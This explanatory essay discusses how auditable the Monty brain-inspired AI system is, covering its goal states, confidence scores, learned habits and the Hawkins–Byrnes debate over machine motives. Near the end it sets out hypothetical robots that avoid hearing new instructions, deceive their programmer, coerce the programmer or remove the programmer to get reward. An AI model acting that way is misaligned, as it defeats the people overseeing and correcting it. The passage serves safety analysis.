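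The change would also make drawings less useful to an auditor. An auditor can recognise a mug from an unlabelled drawing of its model, but an unlabelled drawing of the researchers and their dogs would show a circle linked to several others, which are linked to more circles. The same drawing could represent planets and their moons. The auditor would need a codebook for the circles and another for the types of link.

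A concept space with coordinates has a similar problem. Suppose a module has stored twenty birds by neck length and leg length. An auditor who plots them can see which birds are alike, but not that the horizontal axis is neck length. The auditor could find out by showing the system birds that differ only in neck length and checking which coordinate changes. This would be much harder for a concept such as fairness, because nobody can vary it by a known amount while keeping everything else the same. If the space has more than three dimensions, a plot also has to leave some out, so two concepts can appear close together when they are far apart. These are inferences, since there is no working example yet.

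Morin suggested adding tags to connect Monty's models to meanings that people understand. The developer pointed out that the list of tags might never end. A cup could be tagged "found in the kitchen" but also "can be used for pouring water", and the second tag matters if the goal is to put out a fire. The tags an auditor needs therefore depend partly on the system's goals.

### How Monty chooses where to look

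Monty's modules express goals as *goal states*, messages that describe a state to bring about. The target can be a position for a sensor or, in future versions, a change in the world, such as a button pressed or an object moved. A learning module's *goal-state generator* produces these messages.

So far, Leadholm and colleagues have tested one way of generating goals, which they call the *hypothesis-testing policy*. Monty used this policy to tell a spoon from a fork, by overlaying its two leading models and looking where they differ most. Suppose a module's best guess is a mug and its second-best is a can of soup. The module aligns the two models so that its estimated location on the mug coincides with its estimated location on the can. If the mug has stored points *xᵢ*, estimated location *x\** and rotation *Q*, and the can has *yⱼ*, *y\** and *P*, the aligned points are

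uᵢ = Q(xᵢ − x\*)  and  vⱼ = P(yⱼ − y\*)

The module then chooses the point uᵢ that is furthest from its nearest vⱼ.

For example, suppose the mug and the can are the same height and both 8 centimetres wide, and the mug's handle sticks out 3 centimetres. Once the models are aligned, every point on the mug's outer wall lies almost exactly on the can. The handle's outermost point is 3 centimetres from the can's wall, so the module sends the sensor there. If the sensor finds a handle, the evidence for the can decreases because its model has no surface there.

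The choice depends on which object is leading, because the policy considers only points on the leading model. If the can were leading, the module could not choose the handle. It would probably choose the centre of the can's lid, about 4 centimetres from the mug's rim. The module can also compare two rotations of the same mug this way to find out which side the handle is on.

With deliberate movements, the finger-like agent was slightly more accurate (96.4% against 95.6%) and took slightly fewer steps (28 against 30). The test used 77 objects in five new rotations each, so the difference in accuracy is about three episodes out of 385. Leadholm and colleagues point out that the agent was already doing well by following edges and curves, and they expect deliberate movements to matter more in harder tasks. The result shows that a module can use its stored models to choose a sensible action without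 further training or reward, but it is weak evidence about how much such planning improves recognition.

### Many modules, one motor system

Each module can issue goal states, and if several arrive at once, the motor system carries out the one with the highest confidence. Leadholm and colleagues calculate confidence by dividing the evidence for the module's best hypothesis by the number of observations the module has received. A module with 30 points of evidence after 20 observations has a confidence of 1.5, so its goal state would be chosen over one from a module with 45 points after 45 observations, whose confidence is 1.0.

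An auditor could read these messages easily, because a log would show which module requested which position and with what confidence, and a simple comparison would show which request was selected. But the message contains only the target, so the auditor would have to examine the sender's two leading models to see why that target was chosen. A thousand modules could send up to a thousand requests for each movement, and most would be rejected. The rejected requests may still be worth reading, because any of them could be selected at the next step.

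An auditor could also mistake the confidence score for a measure of importance. The score reflects how well a module's best hypothesis has matched its observations, which is a reasonable basis for choosing where to look next. But in a kitchen, a module with high confidence that it has detected a mug could outrank one with lower confidence that it has detected a fire. Leadholm and colleagues describe the score as a simple heuristic, and a system that acted on the world would probably need a separate measure of urgency.

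### From alertness to coffee

Clay and colleagues plan to let modules send goal states to each other, so the system can divide a large task into smaller ones. In their example, a person has an innate need for more energy.

1. A module that models ways to become more alert sets the goal of making a cup of coffee.
2. A module that models the kitchen receives this goal and passes a narrower one to a module that models coffee machines.
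3. That module uses its knowledge of how the machine works to set goals simple enough for the motor system, such as moving a finger to a button.
4. The motor system converts these into commands for particular muscles or motors.

If Monty worked like this, an auditor could start from the button press and follow the messages upwards, finding that the button was pressed to run the machine, the machine was run to make coffee, and the coffee was made for alertness. Few AI systems provide such an explicit record of why they acted. Monty's published experiments don't include such a chain, so nobody knows how clear the record would be in practice.

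The messages would probably become harder to read towards the top. "Finger at this point on the button" has coordinates in the room, but "more alert" would be a position in some abstract space, and the auditor would need to know what its axes mean. The chain could also branch. For example, a single movement to turn on the kitchen light could serve one module's goal of making coffee and another's goal of finding a key. An auditor who stopped at the first explanation would miss the second.

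### When practice replaces planning

Some movements would not appear in such a record. Clay and colleagues distinguish *model-based* policies, which use a module's object models, from *model-free* policies, which respond directly to what the sensors detect. They expect that actions that at first require careful planning can become model-free after many repetitions, much as a cyclist stops thinking about balance. This saves computation and makes the movements faster.

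When an action becomes a habit, an auditor loses the explanation for it. The first time a robot made coffee, the log would contain a chain of goal states. After the hundredth time, the sight of the machine might trigger the whole sequence. The motor system has no models of objects, so the auditor would have no object model to draw there. The habit could also remain after the model it was learned from is gone. If an auditor deleted the model of the coffee machine, the robot might still reach for the button, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that another module had a copy of the model.

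Monty's model-free policies are currently short rules that programmers wrote, and anyone can read them in the source code. Learned habits would be harder to read, but an auditor could prepare for them by saving the goal states from when the system was still planning each step.

### Hawkins's case for a map without motives

The coffee example starts from a need that no learning module explains. Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* that the brain works this way too, and that this makes intelligent machines much less dangerous than many people fear. In his illustration, older parts of the brain signal hunger. The neocortex supplies two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live, but attaches no value to either. The older parts associate tigers with danger and block the second route.

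A machine that copied only the neocortex would therefore have no desires, and designers would have to add any goals. Hawkins thinks such a machine is unlikely to pursue a harmful goal and resist attempts to stop it. To do so, it would have to accept its first instruction but ignore all later ones, and he sees no reason why anyone would design it that way. It would also need control over enough of the world's resources to keep people from intervening. He expects engineers to build in safeguards, like those that make a car brake for an obstacle even if the driver is pressing the accelerator.

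The current version of Monty fits this argument well. It learns objects without rewards, and the same model of a mug could serve any purpose. Its programmers wrote its aims, such as exploring an object and telling two hypotheses apart, so an auditor can find them in the code however many models the modules have stored. If someone used such a system only to answer questions and left every decision to people, reading its few built-in aims might be enough.

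### Byrnes on where the motives come from

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, largely accepts Hawkins's account of the neocortex but rejects this conclusion. He explains his objections in a review of the book and defends them in the Numenta forum thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. He agrees that a world model has no goals of its own. But people will want machines that do things, and he argues that nobody knows how to write the part that supplies the motives.

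Byrnes gives the example of a robot that has to build a settlement on Mars. He assumes that a fairly simple program judges the robot's plans, because a program intelligent enough to understand them would need motives too. The settlement needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear and the gear needs a lubricant, but a simple program has no concept of a lubricant. It can only learn that certain patterns of activity in the world model tend to lead to good results, and give them a high value without any information about what they mean.

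Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. The program's standard may be a poor substitute for what people want, as when a machine that runs a company is told only to raise the share price. Or the learned values may drift from the standard. His example of the second is Hawkins himself, whose book encourages readers to let the neocortex thwart the older brain.

He also argues that a machine could ignore later instructions even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a robot values fetching coffee, and its owner is about to ask for tea instead. The robot judges its options by its current values. If it listens, the coffee will not arrive, so a plan to avoid hearing the new instruction scores higher.

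One forum member objected that a sensible robot would be rewarded for pleasing its owner, so it would have no reason to make unwanted coffee. The member also suggested combining many reward signals, as animals do, to make the system harder to trick. Byrnes agreed that doing what the owner wants is a good goal, but said the difficulty is giving a robot that goal. In his example, a programmer rewards a robot by pressing a button, and the robot could learn to value any of three things, with different consequences.

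| What the robot comes to value | What it might do |
|---|---|
| The programmer's approval | Deceive the programmer when it expects not to be caught |
| The programmer pressing the button | Force the programmer to keep pressing it |
| The button being pressed | Get rid of the programmer and press it itself |

All three happen together during training, so the robot's behaviour may not show which one it values. Byrnes thinks the button is a promising method only if researchers become able to look inside the robot and tell which it is. Ideally, he would like people to be able to reward a robot for doing the right thing for the right reason.

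Another forum member suggested avoiding the problem by building a model of the cortex that only predicts. It could forecast whether it will rain next month, and a person would decide what to do. But a third member pointed out that even giving an answer is an action, and something has to select it. Byrnes once favoured systems without rewards, but came to doubt that they could be very capable. He thinks that solving a hard problem requires choosing which lines of thought to pursue, and that in people this choice depends on expected reward.

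Hawkins's argument is convincing for a system whose designers write all of its aims, as Monty's do now, but much weaker for one that learns what to value. Clay and colleagues write that future versions of Monty will certainly use advanced learning techniques, including reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards. They haven't said how they would choose the rewards.

In such a system, an auditor would have to read the learned values and the world model together, because the values would show only that the robot values some pattern highly, and the auditor would need the world model to tell what the pattern represents. In Byrnes's example, Monty's readable geometry would help the auditor recognise the button, which has a shape and a place that could be drawn, but not the programmer's approval, which has neither. It would therefore be easier to find evidence of the most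 dangerous motive than to confirm the one the programmer intended.
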